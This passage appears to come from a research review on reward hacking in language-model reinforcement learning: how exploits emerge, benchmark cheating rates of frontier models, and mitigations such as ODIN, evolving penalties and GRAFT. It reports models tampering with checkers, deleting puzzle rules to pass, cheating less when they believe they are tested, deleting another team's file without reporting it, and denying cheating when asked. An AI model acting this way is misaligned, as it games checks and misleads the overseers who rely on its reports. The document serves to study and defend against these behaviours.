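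In that last case, the exploit appears late. By the time reward-seeking reaches 1% of responses, ordinary responses already earn about 0.6, three times what they earned at the start. Competence therefore improves first, and then reward-seeking spreads quickly. A habit that starts ten times as rare needs about ten times as many tasks to appear, which fits the roughly straight line that *Physics of RL* finds on a logarithmic plot.

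Reward-seeking can also become dominant if it starts with no advantage in reward but improves faster. This is difficult when it is rare, because it gets little practice. If it appears in one response per thousand, it would need to be 999 times as learnable as an equally good ordinary strategy to keep pace. But if practice at working out what one grader checks transfers to a thousand other graders, reward-seeking gets about as much useful practice as the ordinary strategy.

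Simplicity may therefore play a role that a task-by-task ranking would not show. Suppose each trick that works on only one task takes 50 bits to describe, and a general strategy for satisfying graders takes 1,100. The trick is simpler for any single task, but once training covers more than 22 tasks, the general strategy takes fewer bits than a separate trick for each. The hard-coding exploit that Deng and colleagues report may be a small example. It worked on every problem and eventually displaced faulty programs that each worked on only one.

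The toy model is still far from able to forecast which exploits appear later. *Physics of RL* acknowledges several unrealistic assumptions, such as that ordinary improvement at a task does not help reward-seeking responses, and proposes testing them on small language models. The model also includes no penalty for reasoning about the grader, which could matter if training penalises long answers. Højmark and colleagues did not measure the learnabilities or how well each strategy transferred, so their results are consistent with the model but don't test it.

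Some evidence points in the other direction. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that reinforcement learning in simple text-based grid worlds locked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters into locally rewarding strategies early. If a policy stops exploring once it finds a rewarding strategy, it may never get the practice it needs to learn a better one.

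### Cheating by current models

The best current models rarely cheat on at least one broad test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, averages cheating rates over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as covering 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

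| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

So more capable models don't inevitably cheat more, but the rates depend heavily on the test. Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. The following month, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

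A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The post calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative. On the same group's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score.

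### The first exploit and the worst one

These results do not suggest that the earliest exploit will be the most harmful. A policy that answers every mathematics problem with a bracket is useless, but anyone who reads one answer will notice, whereas a wrong program that passes the obvious tests could go unnoticed for months. In Wang and colleagues' runs with planted biases, self-praise appeared last on both datasets and lowered the scores most.

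However, harm doesn't simply increase with complexity, because some harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong file, take no special skill. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

An early exploit that does little damage can also lead to worse ones. InternetUA reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour.

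## Can knowing the order prevent the hack?

A developer who knows which exploit will come first can block it, but the policy may then learn another, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern their policy exploited. Deng and colleagues instead delayed hacking by reordering the training problems. Years earlier, image-classification researchers had found a way to use learning order without knowing what the shortcut was.

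### Learning from a biased network's mistakes

If a network learns a shortcut first, the examples it gets wrong early on are mostly ones where the shortcut fails. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) based a training method on this in *Learning from Failure*. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in up to 99.5% of the training images. In ordinary training, the loss on matching images fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on the other images rose at first and fell later.

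Their method trains two networks at once. The first is supposed to rely on the shortcut, so its loss function exaggerates whatever it learns early. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

and its gradient is $p^q$ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.7$, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual gradient, while one at $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%. The first network therefore goes on learning from images that the shortcut explains and mostly ignores the rest.

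The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each example gets the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1 + \ell_2}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks on that example. Suppose the second network gives every correct label a probability of 0.6. If the first network gives 0.95 to an image with the matching colour, that image gets a weight of 0.09. If it gives 0.05 to an image with the wrong colour, that image gets 0.85, so it counts more than nine times as much.

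When colour matched 99.5% of the training images, this raised accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA, accuracy at classifying hair colour rose from 52.5% to 81.2% for people who didn't fit the usual link between hair colour and gender. With colour matching 99% of the images, the full method scored 74.0%, but it scored only 49.9%, about the same as no correction, when the first network used ordinary cross-entropy instead of the exaggerated loss. A network trained in the ordinary way also learns something about the digits, so its mistakes are a poorer guide to where colour fails to predict the digit.

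The method assumes that the shortcut is the easier feature. Nam and colleagues also reversed the task, making colour the correct answer and the digit the misleading cue. An ordinary network scored 99.97%, so there was nothing to correct. But the weighting formula can't detect this case, because it treats whatever the first network learned as the shortcut.

That could do real damage when labels are noisy. Suppose someone applied the method to preference pairs in which the correct answer wins 75% of the time, and the first network learned correctness. With $q = 0.7$, that network would come to give the correct answer a 97.5% chance of winning. If the second network still gave both answers 50%, each pair in which the wrong answer won would get a weight of 0.84, and each of the others 0.035. The mislabeled quarter of the data would have about eight times the total weight of the rest, so the second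 network would start by learning to prefer wrong answers.

The method could overshoot even if the first network did learn length. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the same calculation gives the pairs won by the shorter answer nearly twice the total weight of the others. The second network would then start by favouring short answers. The weighting suits datasets in which almost every label is right, which isn't true of preference data.

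*Just Train Twice* (2021) is a simpler version of the idea. It trains an ordinary network with regularisation, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second network. The method needs no shortcut labels in the training data, but it can use some in a small validation set, and only someone who knows what the shortcut is can provide them. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) also looks for shortcuts early in training.

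Reweighting is hard to apply when the data contains no counterexamples. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, change the network's features instead. They attach a small auxiliary network to a middle layer and train it to predict the label from the features available there. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the layers below it until its predictions are spread evenly over the classes. This erases features simple enough to compute by that depth and leaves the higher layers to learn others. Accuracy improved by about 11% in relative terms on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and by 3.2% on BAR, which contains photographs of people doing things in typical places.

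BAR's training set has no counterexamples, according to Tiwari and Shenoy. Nam and colleagues' method, which gives hard examples extra weight, still raised accuracy on BAR from 51.9% to 63.0%, so this weighting can help even without counterexamples.

Tiwari and Shenoy warn that the simple feature may be the right one to use, so they use validation accuracy to choose how much of it to erase, including none. This safeguard would be weak for a reward model. If the validation pairs come from the same annotators as the training pairs, they contain the same preference for length, and erasing length would lower validation accuracy.

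A forecast that fine-tuning will exploit length first would add nothing to any of these methods, which depend instead on the ordering claim being true of the data.

### Taking length out of the reward

Developers of reward models usually start with a bias they can name. A method called ODIN gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, which read the same features. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$, and training fits their sum to the preferences:

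$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Additional loss terms push $r_L$ to correlate with length and push the correlation between $r_Q$ and length towards zero. The length head can then account for preferences that come from length, and the quality head doesn't have to. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

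*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares ODIN with standard PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. PPO increased the average answer length from about 140 tokens to between 331 and 346, while ODIN increased it to between 191 and 198. GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policies' answers to the starting models' about 62% of the time, compared with about 56% for standard PPO.

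This is a good result, but zero correlation is a crude target because it also removes any credit that longer answers deserve. Fein and colleagues' linear correction, which worked for length and hedging but not for sycophancy, has the same limitation. Both methods also require developers to name the bias in advance, so a reliable forecast would help them decide which bias to remove.

### When removing one bias moves another

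A length penalty is the most direct correction, since it subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each token. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested one on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GRPO and a much larger reward model, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
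| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. The paper describes this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, a failure it calls reward bias substitution. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them.

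The covariance formula for training with a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Subtracting $\lambda$ for each unit of length $\ell$ changes the average of any other feature $f$ by about

$$-\frac{\lambda\,\text{Cov}(f,\ell)}{\beta}$$

Under a small length penalty, each feature moves in proportion to its correlation with length. If confidence has a correlation of −0.3 with length, a penalty that shortens answers by half a standard deviation raises confidence by 0.15 standard deviations. The same formula predicts lower accuracy if longer answers are more often correct.

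On this account, the change may mostly be a side effect of making answers shorter, and the policy need not have learned a new exploit. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels, so the reward model alone had no measurable effect on confidence in these runs. The result is the same for users, but a side effect would be easier to forecast, because a developer could measure the correlations in the policy's answers before adding the penalty.

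Such a forecast could still be wrong. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. The responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty should increase sycophancy, but the penalised policies showed no significant increase.

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing the policies that the original and corrected rewards produce. The rows below show what happens to true quality, and the columns show whether any proxy feature other than the targeted one changes.

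| True quality | Other proxy features stay the same | Another proxy feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty falls in the bottom right cell. The same correction can fall in a different cell if developers estimate the bias on a different dataset. The paper treats this as a separate failure.

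Ordinary audits score the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that no such score can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows every answer's true quality. The proof constructs four starting policies that share a reward model, correction and audit data. Every audit therefore gives the same result for all four, but training leads each policy to a different outcome. The covariance formula suggests why, since the correlations that matter are those in the policy's own answers.

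One published correction estimates how much of the reward comes from length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newest reward models ended up penalising length, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The pooled figure would therefore be misleading for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. With one reward model, the correction also made choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions to school mathematics problems 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

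The paper recommends training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. It also recommends repeating this with at least two different starting policies. None of the 30 published studies it surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded by this standard. The proposed test can rule out substitution only among the features that someone measures, so a forecast of likely exploits would help in choosing which features to measure.

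### Finding exploits as they appear

Beigi and colleagues search for exploits before the real training begins. They train one policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while training a classifier on the reward model's activations to tell exploits from good answers. The policy also earns reward for fooling the classifier, so it has to keep finding new exploits. In the real training, they multiply the reward by a power of the classifier's estimate that the answer is genuine.

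With Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced average length from 341 tokens under PPO to 157. In a separate experiment, it cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 36.4% with almost no loss of helpfulness. Using the discovered exploits to retrain the reward model instead left sycophancy at 43.1%. The method doesn't need a named exploit, and its first stage forecasts exploits by trial, without measuring simplicity.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, wait for exploits to show up during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model checks every new answer against that list. The reward becomes

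$$r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n(x,y)$$

where $n$ is the number of listed habits that the answer shows. Penalties leave the list when none of the policy's sampled answers trigger them any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The "late" columns give average benchmark scores over the last quarter of training.

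| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, late | With penalties, best | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The counselling benchmark averages five ratings, one of which covers repeated phrases and formulaic replies, the kind of fault many of the penalties target. The penalties helped that rating most, but the late advantage still averages about 0.29 points on the other four, compared with 0.45 overall, so the improvement wasn't confined to what the penalties measured.

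These habits would have been hard to name beforehand. Trained on the reward model alone, the counselling policy began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none. The creative writing policy put the word "galactic" in nearly every story, whatever the prompt. Opening with "Okay" is about as simple as a habit can be, so a forecast might have included it, but thousands of other opening words are just as simple.

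Retraining the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good answers with answers showing the discovered habits, then trained a new policy, which hacked the new reward model in mostly different ways. This suggests that a list of known exploits is less valuable than a process for finding new ones. A forecast could still help at the start, because the penalty method acts only after a habit has appeared in the policy's answers. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as quickly under this method until the relevant penalty was added.

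### Letting the policy hack, then removing the habit

Penalties can also teach a model to use hacks that its monitor doesn't detect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues in which a model can tamper with the program that checks its solution. Their monitor detected only one hack, replacing the checker with one that always passes. When they penalised that hack, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped using it but learned to delete the rule against using a number twice, which it did in about 26% of its answers. The monitor missed this, so a developer relying on it would have thought the model was honest.

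Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and controls which parameters learn from each answer. It adds two sets of neurons to the frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flags an answer, only the discardable set is updated, at double strength. All other answers update both sets. The model also trains on separate programming problems that it can't hack, with the discardable set switched off. After training, the developer deletes the discardable set.

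Before the deletion, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and when tested on a version that didn't allow hacking, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. Training the same neurons without separating the updates gave similar puzzle scores but left hacking at about 22%.

The undetectable hacks never became common in this experiment. Ward and colleagues suggest that the detectable one pre-empted them, since a policy that already earns full reward from one hack gains little from another. If so, knowing the order would be useful, because the monitor should cover the exploit that comes first.

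Ranking the hacks by their starting rates happens to give the correct order in this environment. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the checker in 2.0% of its answers, deleted the rule in 1.6% and substituted an easier problem in 0.8%. The most common hack took over when nothing blocked it, and the second most common took over when the penalty did. The gap between 2.0% and 1.6% is too small for this to be a strong test of exposure, and replacing the checker is arguably also the simplest of the three hacks.

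Pre-emption can't be the whole explanation. In some experiments with a much smaller model, the policy kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, yet deleting the discardable neurons still reduced these hacks. In one experiment, the policy earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed". A penalised policy learned to write "indeed" every time, while GRAFT suppressed both words. Perhaps the discardable neurons learned a general tendency to add such words.

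GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises some of the hacks, so a developer has to name at least one kind. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports that the underlying technique works with 40% to 50% of labels missing, but that a version without labels isn't yet realistic. GRAFT can also fail if the policy hacks so consistently that it never produces an honest answer to learn from. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. They also chose environments in which penalties fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail elsewhere.

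Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle without changing the network. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "make the tests pass by any means", then removes it before deployment. If the model already cheats when told to, training puts less pressure on it to cheat by default.

The effect is easiest to see in supervised fine-tuning. For an example that contains a cheat, the gradient on the log-odds of cheating is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of cheating. Without the instruction, $p$ might be 0.02 and the gradient 0.98. If the instruction raises $p$ to 0.9, the gradient falls to 0.1, and some of what the model still learns may depend on the instruction being present.

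*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) recommends the technique when developers can't prevent hacking, since some hacks are hard to detect. In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, it reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than it did with GRAFT. The two methods did about equally well in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking. The prompt has to describe the trait, at least in general terms. A forecast could help developers write it, although a general instruction like "cheat if you can" may cover many exploits that nobody has listed.

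### Running RLHF last

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rufus-Air* how Amazon trained an open model in eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, where programs can check the answers. Instruction following and three kinds of tool use come next, and RLHF comes last. Chang and colleagues put stages with easily gamed rewards later so that the model spends less time under pressure to exploit them.

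The format of the reward doesn't determine the order of the stages. Instruction following uses a language model as a judge, but it comes before two stages that use rule-based rewards or tests. Chang and colleagues reason that the policy already follows instructions fairly well, which leaves little room to game the judge. They saw no serious hacking at that stage, but they consider it a real risk in RLHF, where a judge scores open-ended answers.

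The last stage raised the model's win rate on difficult user requests from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on two of the three search benchmarks hardly changed, while the score on the third fell from 54.0% to 51.4%. These scores come from one order of stages, so they can't show how much hacking the order prevented.

Moving RLHF to the end of training doesn't make it shorter. Any benefit from the move might come from needing less RLHF once the model is already capable, or from having no later stages that could spread a bad habit, as later training spread ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. But Chang and colleagues point out that the order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters. Any habit that RLHF teaches at the end also goes straight to users.

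This approach requires only a judgement about which rewards are easiest to game, not knowledge of a specific exploit. Measuring each judge's false-positive rate, and how often the starting policy produces the patterns that judge accepts, could make the judgement less of a guess.
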